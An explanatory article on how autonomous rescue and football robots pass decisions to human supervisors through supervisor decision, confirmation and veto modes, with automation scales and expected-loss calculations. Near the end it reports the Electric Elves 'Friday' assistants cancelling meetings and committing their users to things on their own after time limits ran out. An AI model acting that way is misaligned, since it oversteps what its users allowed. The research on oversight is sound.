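# Supervisor Decision, Confirmation and Veto: How Autonomous Robots Put Their Decisions to a Human

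## What supervising an autonomous robot involves

An autonomous robot can do much of a task by itself, but at some points it has several possible next steps, and a person or a rule has to pick one. Search and rescue is a common example. A robot in a partly collapsed building detects a warm shape on its thermal camera, which may be a trapped person or a heating pipe. The robot could report a victim, discard the sighting, or drive closer and collect more data. A false report sends rescuers through unstable rubble unnecessarily, but a trapped person may die if the robot wrongly discards the sighting.

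In *An Event-based Communication Concept for Human Supervision of Autonomous Robot Teams*, Petersen and von Stryk (2011) have a human decide whether a robot has found a victim. Their robot combines readings from a daylight camera, a thermal camera and a laser range finder to detect a possible victim. In their design, it then sends the images and a map to a human, who confirms the detection, rejects it or has the robot look again. The robot could instead select an answer and wait for confirmation, act on its answer unless a human vetoes it in time, or settle the matter without a human, by a fixed default, at random or by computation. A query is a decision, with its possible answers, that a robot passes on in one of these ways. Researchers have mostly compared these ways two or three at a time, and no known experiment covers them all.

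### Supervisors and operators

Engineers call the wider arrangement supervisory control. A machine with sensors, motors and a computer runs by itself for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally reprograms it or takes over. Much of the early work concerned undersea vehicles. In the 1970s divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a fully autonomous replacement.

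An experimental manipulator arm at MIT from those years shows how a person and a robot can divide the work. To take a nut off a bolt, the person placed the gripper on the nut once and recorded the position. The arm then gripped the nut, turned it half a circle and tugged. If the tug met resistance, the nut was still on, so the arm let go and turned again. If it met none, the program ended and control returned to the person. The person could also interrupt the program at any time by pulling the control stick.

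A Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) text divides supervision into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring the automation, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Answering a robot's query involves some diagnosing and some intervening, but the robot chooses when to ask.

Petersen and von Stryk take their distinction between a supervisor and an operator from the researcher Jean Scholtz. A supervisor specifies goals and intentions, while an operator controls the robot's individual actions. In the collapsed building, a supervisor might choose which rooms the robot searches first or judge whether it can cross a stretch of rubble, and an operator would drive it there. In the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man Machine?* (2018), the engineer Mary Cummings defines supervisory control more broadly, as any control in which a computer mediates between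 the person and the task, which would include much remote driving. The narrower definition is more useful for queries, because a person who sets goals and leaves the driving to the robot will learn of many decisions only if the robot passes them on.

### Why one person cannot follow every robot

Steering usually takes one operator per robot, but one person can supervise several. Researchers call the number of robots one person can run at once fan-out. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood describe it as roughly activity time divided by interaction time. Activity time is how long a robot keeps working usefully on an instruction, and interaction time is how long the person needs to give one. If a robot works for ten minutes on an instruction that takes two minutes to give, one person can keep about five robots busy.

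A supervisor's attention still limits how many robots one person can control. Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues (2008), in *Scaling effects in multi-robot control*, had people control four, eight or twelve robots in a realistic simulation of urban search and rescue. Performance improved from four robots to eight and got worse from eight to twelve. As the number of robots grew, workload rose and each robot contributed less. Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009), in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, reported the same pattern for people doing the full task, in a study that also split the task into exploring and looking for victims. The two research teams overlap, so the second result may not be fully independent. Both papers point to a limit of eight to twelve robots.

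That limit applies to direct control. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a field experiment, part of a US defence research agency (DARPA) programme, built around a single operator commanding more than 150 autonomous vehicles. The team deployed its swarms by giving them mission-level objectives, a very different job from plotting routes for a dozen robots. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, consider it impractical to name one universal number, because the limit depends on the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour.

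One limit on a supervisor is situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. In Mica Endsley's standard definition, these are three levels. A supervisor might see on the map that a robot has not moved for a minute, understand that it has caught on a step, and expect its battery to die before it reaches the next room. The concept comes from aviation, where a pilot has to do this for one aircraft. A supervisor of a dozen robots would have to follow a dozen video streams, maps and battery levels, and Petersen and von Stryk argue that nobody can do that for long.

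They propose that a supervisor make do with a coarser picture, which they call situation overview. It covers whether each robot is healthy, what it is doing, and whether the team as a whole is making progress. A team can perform badly even when each robot performs well, for example if every robot in an office building explores the same room.

Giving robots more to do by themselves relieves the person supervising them, but may also make that person less aware of what is happening. In *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011) tested pairs of people in charge of 24 robots. Some pairs set waypoints by hand, while others had software that planned the paths. Automatic planning improved performance, but measures of how the pairs worked suggested that it may weaken situation awareness.

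Workload, the mental effort a task demands, is the other constraint. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate it, for example with NASA's Task Load Index questionnaire. Hunt and colleagues ran two studies with 34 people in all. Participants watched seven-second clips of a drone swarm in which one drone vanished, then reported its colour and rated their workload from one to seven. After the swarm shrank slightly, they tended to rate the workload at least as high as when it had been the smaller size all along. Small increases tended to have the opposite effect. The effects were modest and faded with larger changes, and the task involved only monitoring, not making decisions. Still, a supervisor's workload seems to depend partly on what came just before, as well as on the current number of robots.

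Petersen and von Stryk have the robots send short messages instead of continuous streams. Notifications tell the supervisor, for example, that a robot has finished a room or a sensor has failed. Queries ask the supervisor to make a decision that the robot cannot make well enough or does not have the authority to make. Victim recognition used to be a clear case of inability. Wang and Lewis, in *Mixed-initiative multirobot control in USAR*, wrote that people commonly did this work, even when nothing had gone wrong, because sensors and pattern recognition were limited. Recognition software has improved greatly since then, but a rescue service might still reserve the decision for a person, however accurate the robot is.

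The number of messages also matters. If there are too few, the supervisor loses the overview. Too many cause stress or, if most of the robot's decisions are trivial, complacency, so that the supervisor misses a wrong one.

A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it against other evidence. For example, a supervisor might confirm the robot's label of the warm shape as a victim, although the camera image next to it plainly shows a pipe. If the robot raises no alarm, the same bias can lead the supervisor to miss a person who is visible in the image.

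### Levels of automation and the loop

How much of a task belongs to the machine is a matter of degree. The usual yardstick is a ten-step scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Thomas Sheridan was an MIT engineer and a central figure in research on supervisory control. In plain words, following the version in *Autonomy*, a chapter of an online survey of human-robot interaction, the steps are:

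1. The human does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer cuts the list to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the human afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the human only on request.
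9. The computer acts and informs the human only if it selects to do so.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the human.

If the supervisor is busy elsewhere and doesn't respond, a robot at step 5 waits, while a robot at step 6 goes ahead.

People also describe these arrangements by where the human stands relative to "the loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A human is in the loop if the machine cannot act until the human does something. A human on the loop watches a machine that acts by itself, and can step in. A human out of the loop has no part in the decision. Roughly, steps 1 to 5 put the human in the loop, step 6 puts them on it, and the higher steps put them out of it, although a person told immediately of an action at step 7 may still be able to undo it. The aviation safety site SKYbrary treats the debate over keeping people in the loop as a debate about which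 level of automation to use, and I don't expect the three phrases to be more precise than that.

In human-factors research, "out of the loop" often has a second meaning: a person still has formal authority but has lost track of what the automation is doing. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved and reduce such problems. A supervisor with a veto can therefore be formally on the loop while no longer following what the robot is doing.

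A single number also describes a whole robot poorly. *Autonomy* cites Miller and Parasuraman's point that such scales are most useful for one subtask at a time, and that a score for an entire system is an average. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) refined the scheme by separating four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The rescue robot might scan rooms and classify warm shapes automatically, let the supervisor decide whether a shape is a victim, and then drive on by itself.

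A robot's queries concern its decision-making, but its other functions also affect the supervisor's answer. The supervisor judges from images the robot gathered and often from a label its software attached.

### Early robots that asked people questions

*Robot, asker of questions* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003) describes an early system in which a robot asks a person questions. In this approach, called collaborative control, the human is a resource for the robot, supplying information and judgment much as another module of its software would.

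Eight volunteers unfamiliar with the system drove a small robot around a cluttered laboratory from a handheld computer. Each session took about an hour. The volunteers were closer to operators than to supervisors, since they commanded the robot's motions as well as answering its questions. When the robot had a question, a small indicator blinked on the screen. To reply, the volunteer had to notice the blinking, stop what they were doing and open the question. The researchers provoked some questions by feeding in false sensor readings or secretly stalling the motors with a remote emergency stop.

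Volunteers responded very differently to the same question. When the robot halted, reported a high temperature and asked for a new safety limit, two volunteers set the limit as high as they could, and one of them said this was to avoid further interruptions. Another raised it only a little and expected the robot to ask again. Setting a high limit also prevents many later questions, which the designer may not have intended.

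People grew tired of repeated questions. The battery voltage fluctuated during hard turns, so the robot could stop and ask for a new power limit several times in a row. One volunteer compared the questions to email spam and ignored the blinking, assuming it was the same question again. Another was asked about temperature, a narrow gap and driving speed in quick succession, and gave up answering until the robot refused to move. Fong and colleagues concluded that human help is a limited resource and that people will stop cooperating with a robot that asks too often.

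In this small, qualitative study, the researchers found that the dialogue helped novices understand what problem the robot was having. Experts were less satisfied, mostly because they got tired of answering, but they also said the questions helped them keep track of the system. Some questions were hard to answer. "Can I drive through?" came with a picture from the forward camera, and one volunteer wanted more information about where the robot was and what it meant to drive through. The study did not measure workload or task performance, and it had no comparison group driving a robot that asked no questions, so it cannot establish that asking improves a team's performance.

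Volunteers sometimes didn't answer the robot's questions because they hadn't noticed them. Some questions had a time limit and disappeared from the screen when it ran out. One volunteer who had missed several said afterwards that she would have replied right away if she had seen the indicator flashing. The robot kept a log of the whole dialogue. Three volunteers looked at it when the researchers reminded them that it existed, but they rarely opened it after that, even when they saw a question vanish.

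## The query modes and how each one works

In 2011 Karen Petersen and Oskar von Stryk, computer scientists at the Technical University of Darmstadt, described three ways for a robot to put a decision to its supervisor. Two came from earlier work by Mary Cummings and others on one person controlling several unmanned aircraft. That work had distinguished management by consent, where the person has to approve the machine's choice, from management by exception, where the machine goes ahead unless the person vetoes it. Petersen and von Stryk added a third mode, in which the robot makes no choice, and gave the veto two separate timers.

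### What the robot sends and what silence means

In supervisor decision, the mode Petersen and von Stryk use for victims, the robot lists the possible answers without pre-selecting one. If the rescue robot finds a warm shape behind a fallen wall, it sends the supervisor its images and map with the three possible answers (report, discard or look again). It acts only after the supervisor selects an answer and confirms it.

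In confirmation, the robot selects an answer, such as "report a victim", and proposes it to the supervisor along with the alternatives. The supervisor can accept it or pick another. The robot still does nothing about the shape until the supervisor replies.

In veto, the robot also selects "report a victim" and tells the supervisor, but it starts a timer. If the supervisor objects before time runs out, the robot drops its answer. Otherwise it sends the report.

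If the supervisor doesn't answer, the decision is held up in the first two modes but goes through in veto. Petersen and von Stryk set no time limit on supervisor decision or confirmation, so if the supervisor never opens the message, a trapped person could go unreported until the mission ends. In veto, the robot treats silence as agreement, but it can't tell whether the supervisor looked at the image and agreed, was busy with another robot, or lost the radio link. A designer could at least rule out a lost link by starting the clock only once the query appears on the supervisor's screen, but the scheme has no such step.

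Adding a time limit can turn one mode into another. If a confirmation query accepts its own proposal after a minute without a response, it is a veto with a one-minute delay. If it cancels the proposal instead, the robot needs something else to do. A supervisor decision with a time limit needs a default answer, chosen beforehand by the designer, in case the supervisor doesn't respond.

Waiting for a reply delays a robot less in some tasks than in others. A robot with an open query may not carry out the decision in question until the supervisor replies, but it can do other work in the meantime, such as searching the next room. A robot at the edge of a rubble field with nowhere else to go can only wait.

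Petersen and von Stryk remark, without testing it, that supervisor decision and confirmation "make no difference for the robots", but that the human faces a psychological difference if the robot proposes a selection. In both modes, the robot's program stops, receives one of the listed answers and carries it out. In supervisor decision, the supervisor has to come up with an answer, whereas in confirmation the supervisor can accept the robot's answer without having formed a view of the image at all.

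A robot's software can pre-select an answer only if it has some way of ranking the options. If the thermal camera shows a warm body and the daylight camera shows a pipe, the software may be able to list the options but have no good basis for preferring one. The robot can then ask for a supervisor decision, but it has no sensible answer to propose for confirmation.

### Answers without a supervisor

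In the doctoral thesis *General Concepts for Human Supervision of Autonomous Robot Teams* (Petersen, 2014), a robot can pass a decision to another process instead of a human, and the modes for answering range from fully autonomous to purely human.

A robot can get an answer without a human in three ways. A fixed default is an answer the designer sets in advance, such as always driving closer to a warm shape. A random choice would be reckless when the robot may have found a victim, but may do no harm if two unexplored rooms look equally promising. In an algorithmic choice, software computes the answer from the situation. It might combine the sensor readings into a probability, report a victim above 90 per cent, discard the sighting below 10 per cent, and drive closer for anything in between.

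With all three, nobody asks the supervisor anything, so the robot can act at once and silence has no meaning. The supervisor may still learn the answer afterwards through an ordinary notification.

### The two timers of a veto

The execution delay, which Petersen and von Stryk write as t_exec, is the time the robot waits before it acts on its own answer. The veto window, t_veto, is the time the supervisor has to object. A designer can set the two independently, and either can be longer.

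Petersen and von Stryk suggest a veto query for a robot that is unsure whether it can cross a piece of terrain. Suppose such a robot, which drives at 0.2 metres per second, stops in front of a slope of rubble. It pre-selects "cross" and sends the query, which starts both clocks.

| Seconds after the query | Delay 10 s, window 30 s | Delay 30 s, window 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The robot is standing still; an objection keeps it there | The robot is standing still; an objection keeps it there |
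| 10 | The robot starts to cross; an objection still counts | The window closes; the robot is still standing |
| 18 | The robot is 1.6 m onto the rubble; an objection still counts | An objection has no effect, although the robot has not moved |
| 30 | The robot is 4 m onto the rubble; the window closes | The robot starts to cross, and it is too late to object |

*Towards a General Communication Concept for Human Supervision of Autonomous Robot Teams*, the conference paper that preceded Petersen and von Stryk's journal article, covers both cases. If the delay is longer than the window, the supervisor cannot abort the action once it has started. If the delay is shorter, the supervisor can still object after the start. The journal article mentions only the second case.

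With the settings in the right-hand column, the supervisor can no longer object during the last 20 seconds before the robot moves. Petersen and von Stryk give no reason for this gap, though it might be useful if other robots need notice to plan around the crossing. It could easily mislead a supervisor, since most people would assume they can still stop a robot that hasn't set off. If the two times are equal, the robot starts just as the window closes, which is probably what most people expect of a time-limited veto.

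As defined, veto also gives the supervisor no way to approve a decision early, so it can be slower than confirmation when the supervisor is attentive. A supervisor who agrees with the crossing after two seconds still has to wait out the delay, whereas in confirmation they could have sent the robot off immediately.

How much a late veto achieves depends on the action. Petersen and von Stryk do not say whether it makes the robot stop, turn back or carry out a different answer. On the rubble, a robot that stops after 1.6 metres can probably reverse. But if there is a drop three metres in, the robot reaches it 25 seconds after the query, and a veto in the last five seconds of the 30-second window is too late to prevent the fall.

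The warm shape raises the same problem. If the robot has reported a victim, a late veto can withdraw the report, but the rescuers may already be inside the building. If it has discarded the sighting and driven off, a late veto can send it back, but the minutes it spent elsewhere are lost. If it has only driven closer to take another picture, there is little to undo. A sensible veto window would therefore end when the action becomes hard to reverse, and that point may differ for each answer to the same query.

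### The robot goalkeeper and the ten-step scale

Petersen and von Stryk's other main example is robot football. In the league they describe, teams of three humanoid robots, 30 to 60 centimetres tall, play on a field of four by six metres. The goalkeeper can count its jumps for the ball and the goals the opponents score. If the opponents never shoot, or if they score whether or not the goalkeeper jumps, it may be more useful as an extra field player.

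Petersen and von Stryk suggest veto for this change of tactics, or confirmation if the human wants more control. The league's rules forbid human intervention during play, so a team could use such queries only in practice games or during breaks. The table shows how the decision would work in each mode, with the nearest step on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The particular numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

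| Mode | What happens | If nobody replies | Nearest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor decision | The robot lists "stay in goal" and "move up", and the supervisor picks one | It stays in goal | 2 or 3 |
| Confirmation | The robot proposes moving up and waits for approval | It stays in goal | 5 |
| Veto | The robot announces that it will move up in ten seconds | It moves up | 6 |
| Fixed default | The robot always stays in goal | No reply needed | 7 to 10 |
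| Random choice | The robot tosses a virtual coin | No reply needed | 7 to 10 |
| Algorithmic choice | The robot moves up if the last five shots all went in | No reply needed | 7 to 10 |

The goalkeeper keeps guarding the goal while it waits for an answer, so leaving its confirmation query unanswered has the same result as choosing "stay in goal". The rescue robot's query offers three answers, none of which is to wait, so if the supervisor doesn't respond, the shape is neither reported nor discarded. A designer who picks a mode that waits should know what the robot will do during the wait, because it will keep doing that if the supervisor is absent.

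A late veto can bring the goalkeeper back to its line within seconds, but it cannot undo a goal the opponents have already scored into the empty net.

Petersen and von Stryk do not refer to the scale, and some of the modes match its steps only loosely. Supervisor decision is at step 2 if the robot lists every option and at step 3 if it sends a shortlist. Confirmation follows step 5's rule for when the robot may act, but it also has elements of steps 3 and 4 because the robot shows alternatives and suggests one.

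Veto fits step 6 only if the robot waits until the veto window has closed before acting. If it starts earlier, the supervisor learns of an action already under way and may be able to undo it, which is closer to step 7. A designer can therefore move a robot up the scale by shortening a timer, without changing the name of the mode or anything on the supervisor's screen.

The autonomous answers span four steps because the upper end of the scale classifies them by what the human is told afterwards. How the machine reached its answer does not affect the step. A goalkeeper that decides by coin toss and one that analyses every shot of the match are both at step 7 if they always inform the supervisor.

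### How a decision gets its mode

Before a robot can send a query, its software has to detect that there is something to decide. To do this, Petersen and von Stryk use complex event processing, a set of techniques from databases and sensor networks for finding meaningful patterns in data streams. A simple event might be a battery voltage that falls below a limit. A complex event combines several conditions, such as a voltage that falls below the limit and stays there for several seconds. The added condition filters out faulty measurements and might have spared Fong's volunteers some of the repeated questions that a fluctuating battery caused.

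An event can also be something failing to happen. If a robot intends to move on with its task but reports no progress for a set time, the software raises a "no progress" event. The robot may be stuck or lost.

Each event then gets one or more tags for its topic. For example, a laser range finder failure belongs under both robot health and mapping, because the robot builds its map from the laser's readings. Some tags come automatically from the event's name, so any event whose name begins with "victim." goes under victims. The supervisor can add others during the mission.

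The next step is to classify each notification by severity, as information, a warning or an error, and to give each query one of the three modes. Petersen and von Stryk do not want fixed rules for which decisions the robot makes alone and which it makes with help. They say this should depend on the mission, the supervisor's preferences and how much the supervisor trusts the system. That is reasonable, but it gives the designer no procedure for choosing between confirmation and veto for a particular decision.

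Policies determine which messages the supervisor receives. Each policy either sends or holds back events of a particular kind, tag or level of importance. For example, a supervisor who trusts the robots might hold back everything tagged as progress but still receive "no progress" warnings. A supervisor with little trust in victim detection might want to hear about every warm reading, while a more trusting one might want only those the robot has verified. Petersen and von Stryk advise beginners to start without restrictions and add them once they know what kinds of messages exist.

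Because an event can have several tags, policies can conflict. For example, the event "victim found" is tagged as both victim detection and mission progress. Suppose a supervisor tells the system to send everything about victims, then half an hour later, tired of hearing about every room a robot enters, tells it to hold back all messages about progress. Both policies now apply to "victim found". The system marks the conflict for the supervisor to resolve and follows the newer policy in the meantime, so it stops sending the most important message of the mission.

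The system can raise the conflict as a separate veto query with an execution delay of zero and an endless veto window, so the newer policy applies immediately and the supervisor can overturn it at any time. The supervisor can keep the newer policy, return to the older one, send all the affected events, hold them all back, reset them to the default, or go through them one by one. If the supervisor has switched these queries off, the interface only highlights the affected events.

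Acting first can do harm here, even though the setting is easy to change back. If a robot finds someone ten minutes before the supervisor deals with the conflict, restoring the old policy will not recover the lost time. A safer pre-selection might be to keep sending an event as long as any policy requires it, so that the supervisor misses no messages, though some would be unwanted.

Policies apply to queries as well as to notifications. Petersen and von Stryk describe them as a way of adapting how much the robots decide by themselves, so a robot that is not allowed to send a query presumably makes the decision alone. It can use its pre-selected answer for a confirmation or veto query, but it has no such answer for a supervisor decision, and they do not say what should happen in that case. A supervisor who mutes a topic to reduce interruptions may also be handing over the decisions on that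 topic, perhaps without realising it.

Teams can also store sets of policies for different jobs. One person might monitor victim detection while others monitor the robots' health, each with their own set. Even a critical error then reaches only the person responsible for that topic, which works well as long as someone is watching every topic.

### When the supervisor is busy

Policies can also change automatically with the supervisor's workload. Petersen and von Stryk propose that when several queries are already waiting, the system should send only supervisor decisions and confirmations, because veto queries would probably expire before the supervisor noticed them.

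If six queries are waiting and each takes 20 seconds, a supervisor who works through them in order will reach a seventh after two minutes. If the seventh has a 30-second veto window, it will have closed long before then.

Assuming again that the robot goes ahead with its own answer, the rule makes little difference to any single decision, because the robot would have done the same after an unseen query expired. The rule also makes the record more accurate. An expired veto query that nobody saw leaves a record suggesting that a human had the chance to object, whereas the record shows that the robot decided alone if it never sends the query.

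The effect on a whole mission is more worrying. Queries tend to pile up when several things go wrong together, and under this rule that is when the robots start to decide more by themselves. Petersen and von Stryk give the example of a supervisor who is busy with failing sensors and unstable walking and does not need questions about football tactics. Leaving tactics to the robots is reasonable in that case, but crossing the rubble is also a veto query, and a robot that gets stuck there gives the supervisor another problem.

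The rule also sorts queries by mode, although the reason for it is time. The system would hold back a veto query with a one-hour window, which would not expire in two minutes, and let a trivial confirmation query through. Sorting queries by deadline and by the harm a wrong answer could do would fit that reason better. The system could also turn veto queries into confirmation queries while the supervisor is busy. No robot would then act on those decisions before the supervisor had seen them, but more robots would wait and the queue would grow.

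A notification after the fact would demand less of the supervisor, but it would only help them keep an overview. The robot would cross the rubble without asking and leave a note for the supervisor to read once things had calmed down. By then the robot would have either made it across or failed, so the supervisor could no longer change the decision.

### The 2012 simulation

The Darmstadt researchers' published test of supervision, from 2012, concerns commands that the human gives without being asked. In *Application Independent Supervised Autonomy*, Petersen and von Stryk let people add, delete and change a robot's tasks, assign tasks to it, or release it from them. The software picks the robot's next task by comparing costs. Tasks the supervisor has forbidden get an infinite cost and tasks the supervisor has assigned get a cost of zero, so the software follows the instructions without changing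 how it chooses.

The experiment used simulated copies of two rescue arenas from the RoboCup German Open, a robotics competition, with five victims in each. Five participants each supervised one mission per arena, and the robot ran five missions per arena alone, for a total of ten supervised and ten autonomous missions. The autonomous robot was a strong baseline because its software had won the award for best autonomy at RoboCup 2012 and placed second overall in the rescue competition.

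The robot found significantly more victims with a supervisor. It also searched significantly more ground within 1.5 metres of its path, which Petersen and von Stryk measured because the thermal camera has a much shorter range than the laser. They think the robot may have found more victims because it searched more of this ground.

When working on its own, the robot discarded four victims because it could not reach the position it had calculated for approaching them, or could not see them from there. The same problem occurred several times in the supervised missions, but participants could move the position to a better place.

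The experiment compared supervised robots with unsupervised ones. It did not compare query modes, so it gives no reason to prefer either confirmation or veto. It was also small, with the same five people supervising in both arenas, so the ten supervised missions were not fully independent. Each person supervised only one robot. But the four discarded victims do suggest that discarding a victim is a decision worth a query. In confirmation mode, a robot would have proposed discarding them and waited, and the supervisor could have told it to try from another side.

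The supervisor may also be able to use these commands to intervene after the veto window closes. If the robot has set off across the rubble, the supervisor might still delete the task or switch to manual control. But because the query has expired, the supervisor has to notice the problem without help.

Petersen later reported experiments with real and simulated rescue and football robots, some of them at competitions, and concluded that a human supervisor can significantly improve a robot team's performance. This conclusion also concerns supervision as a whole.

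### Later software from Darmstadt

Later programs from the same university kept confirmation, including FlexBE, which is software for building and running robot behaviours. According to its documentation, Philipp Schillinger developed FlexBE at Darmstadt for Team ViGIR, which took part in the DARPA Robotics Challenge between 2012 and 2015. Von Stryk was an examiner of Schillinger's 2015 master's thesis, *An Approach for Runtime-Modifiable Behavior Control*, which is about changing a robot's behaviour while it runs.

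A FlexBE behaviour is a chain of steps. Each step ends in an outcome, which determines the next step. The designer gives every outcome a required level of autonomy, and the operator sets the robot's current level. If an outcome requires too much autonomy for the current level, the robot stops. The FlexBE tutorial *Execution of a Behavior* demonstrates this with a behaviour that halts partway through and finishes only after the operator permits the outcome. The operator can change the level at any time, even while the robot is working.

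The program's source code, on the documentation site of the robot software platform ROS, lists four levels: Off, Low, High and Full. Suppose the designer of the rescue robot marks "room searched, go to the next" as Low and "victim found, send report" as High. If the operator sets the level to Low, the robot waits for permission at both points. At High, it moves on to the next room by itself but waits before reporting a victim. At Full, it does both without asking. An outcome marked Full needs the operator at every setting, and a comment in the code recommends against using that mark.

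This is close to confirmation. The robot has already worked out what to do next, and it stays where it is if the operator doesn't answer. The main difference is that a single setting controls many decisions, so an operator who is tired of approving room changes can end up switching off the question about victims as well.

*Design and Deployment of an Autonomous Unmanned Ground Vehicle* (2021) describes a firefighting robot that ran on FlexBE in a 2020 competition, where it had to find a heat source in a building and put it out. The operator could have set a level of autonomy for each transition, but the team made all of them fully autonomous, so the robot did not need the operator's permission for any of them. There is little measurement of what such permissions achieve. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls FlexBE a particularly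 important precedent for changing behaviours at runtime, but notes that the original FlexBE paper reports only qualitative success in example scenarios and competitions.

In *Hector UI*, Fabian and von Stryk (2023) describe the group's newer interface for rescue robots. The robot carries out a mission by itself under supervision and, as in the group's earlier work, may ask the operator about victims, here to confirm a possible victim it has detected. They do not say whether the robot pre-selects an answer, so the request could be a confirmation or a supervisor decision in the sense of the 2011 scheme. The operator can also pause or stop the mission at any time without being asked, and has to halt it to change the robot's behaviour in a way the current program doesn't support.

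The screen also has an emergency stop button. Fabian and von Stryk advise using it only in non-critical situations, because its signal travels over an ordinary network and is not guaranteed to arrive. A veto sent over the same network could also get lost, and the robot would then go ahead as if the supervisor had agreed.

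## Formal models of when to ask, wait or act

Every query mode trades the loss from waiting for a person against the loss from acting on a wrong answer. A small calculation can show how the best mode depends on the size of these losses.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the rescue robot is right about a warm shape with probability p = 0.9. A wrong answer carries a penalty of L = 100 and each minute of waiting a penalty of c = 1, in whatever units the rescue service uses to weigh minutes against mistakes. The supervisor takes t = 4 minutes on average to reply. Reply times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of a reply in the next minute is always the same, and a robot that has already waited ten minutes can still expect to wait another four.

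A supervisor who answers without a suggestion is wrong 4 per cent of the time. A supervisor who confirms the robot's answers catches d = 70 per cent of its mistakes and never rejects a correct answer.

| Mode | Cost of waiting | Cost of mistakes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot acts alone | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Supervisor decision | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Confirmation | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Veto with a delay of 2.2 minutes | 2.2 | 7 | 9.2 |

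If the robot acts alone, the expected loss is (1−p)L, or 10. With confirmation, the supervisor misses three of every ten mistakes, so the expected loss from mistakes falls to 3, but waiting adds 4, for a total of 7.

The veto takes a little more work. Suppose the robot always waits for a fixed delay of T minutes and the supervisor can object until then. The chance that the supervisor has not looked in time is e^(−T/4), so the expected loss is

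3 + 7e^(−T/4) + T.

The 3 is the loss from mistakes the supervisor would miss anyway, the middle term is the loss from mistakes the supervisor would have caught with more time, and T is the loss from the delay. The formula ignores the time saved when an early objection ends the wait, because at most 7 queries in 100 draw one. The total loss is lowest, at about 9.2, when T is about 2.2 minutes. If the delay is longer than about five minutes, the veto is worse than not asking.

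The veto does badly here because it has no early approval, so the robot waits out the full delay even though it is usually right. If the supervisor can also approve, the robot waits only until the reply or the deadline, whichever comes first. The expected loss is then

(1−p)(1−d)L + ct + ((1−p)dL − ct)e^(−T/t),

which with these numbers is 7 + 3e^(−T/4). It keeps falling as T grows, so the best delay is unlimited, and a veto with an unlimited delay and a button for early approval is simply confirmation.

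Only the last term of the general formula depends on T. The robot should wait for the supervisor, however long that takes, if (1−p)dL, the loss that the supervisor's check prevents, is greater than ct, the loss from the average wait, and act immediately if it is smaller. No intermediate delay is better than both of these options.

In this example the check prevents a loss of 7, so it is worth an average wait of up to seven minutes. If the supervisor takes eight minutes, confirmation results in a loss of 11 and the robot does better alone. The check justifies a shorter wait when the robot is more accurate. If the robot were right 95 per cent of the time, the check would prevent a loss of only 3.5, which is not worth a four-minute wait.

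Confirmation's narrow lead over supervisor decision depends on how carefully people check. Supervisor decision would be better if a confirming supervisor caught fewer than 60 per cent of the robot's mistakes or rejected more than about one in 90 of its right answers. Automation bias would lower the share of mistakes caught, and only experiments can show by how much.

The all-or-nothing result for the delay depends on the assumptions that each minute of waiting adds the same loss and that a reply is equally likely in every minute. The robot's situation then never changes while it waits, so if waiting was worthwhile at the start, it still is after an hour. Real supervisors reply less regularly. Suppose that four times in five the supervisor is at the screen and replies after one minute on average, and otherwise has just left for an hour. The average loss is 15.8 if the robot waits for the reply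 however long it takes, and still 10 if it acts immediately. With early approval allowed, a deadline of about 3.2 minutes reduces the loss to 6.0. By then, the lack of a reply has raised the chance that the supervisor has left from 20 to about 86 per cent.

A deadline can also pay if waiting becomes more expensive with time, as it would for a trapped person who is losing blood.

### Transfer-of-control strategies

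A robot with a deadline can plan further ahead. It might ask the supervisor, warn the rest of the team that it will be late, ask someone else, and decide by itself only if nobody answers. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published 2002) calls such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy. Each step either hands the decision to a person or machine, or changes an arrangement with the team to gain time. In the paper's notation, H(5)A means "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then let the agent decide". HDA includes a delay, D, such as postponing a meeting.

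The idea came after a software office assistant made some embarrassing mistakes. The Electric Elves project at the University of Southern California gave researchers software agents, each called Friday, that rescheduled meetings, found speakers and ordered lunch. Friday often had to judge whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew better, but constant questions would have been a nuisance.

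An early version of Friday learned from its user's past choices both what to do and when to ask. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. The developers then added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided by itself. One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its time limit ran out. A third postponed a meeting by five minutes almost 50 times. Tambe's own Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, also after its time limit ran out.

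In the terms used for queries, the time limit had turned a supervisor decision into one with a computed default. In two of the four cases, the user did not answer and the software made the decision without a good basis for it.

To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues need to know how good each party's decision is likely to be, how likely each is to reply at any given time, what waiting costs, and what it costs to gain more time. The expected value of "ask, wait until time T, then decide" is

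∫₀ᵀ P(t)(Q_H(t) − W(t)) dt + (chance of no reply by T) × (Q_A(T) − W(T)).

P(t) is the likelihood of a reply at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W is the accumulated cost of waiting. The first part covers every moment at which the human might reply, weighted by how likely a reply is then. The second part covers the cases in which the agent has to decide itself. If the checking supervisor's decision quality is −3, the robot's is −10 and the waiting cost is 1 per minute, the formula gives the same result as the veto with early approval, but with the sign reversed because it measures value instead of loss.

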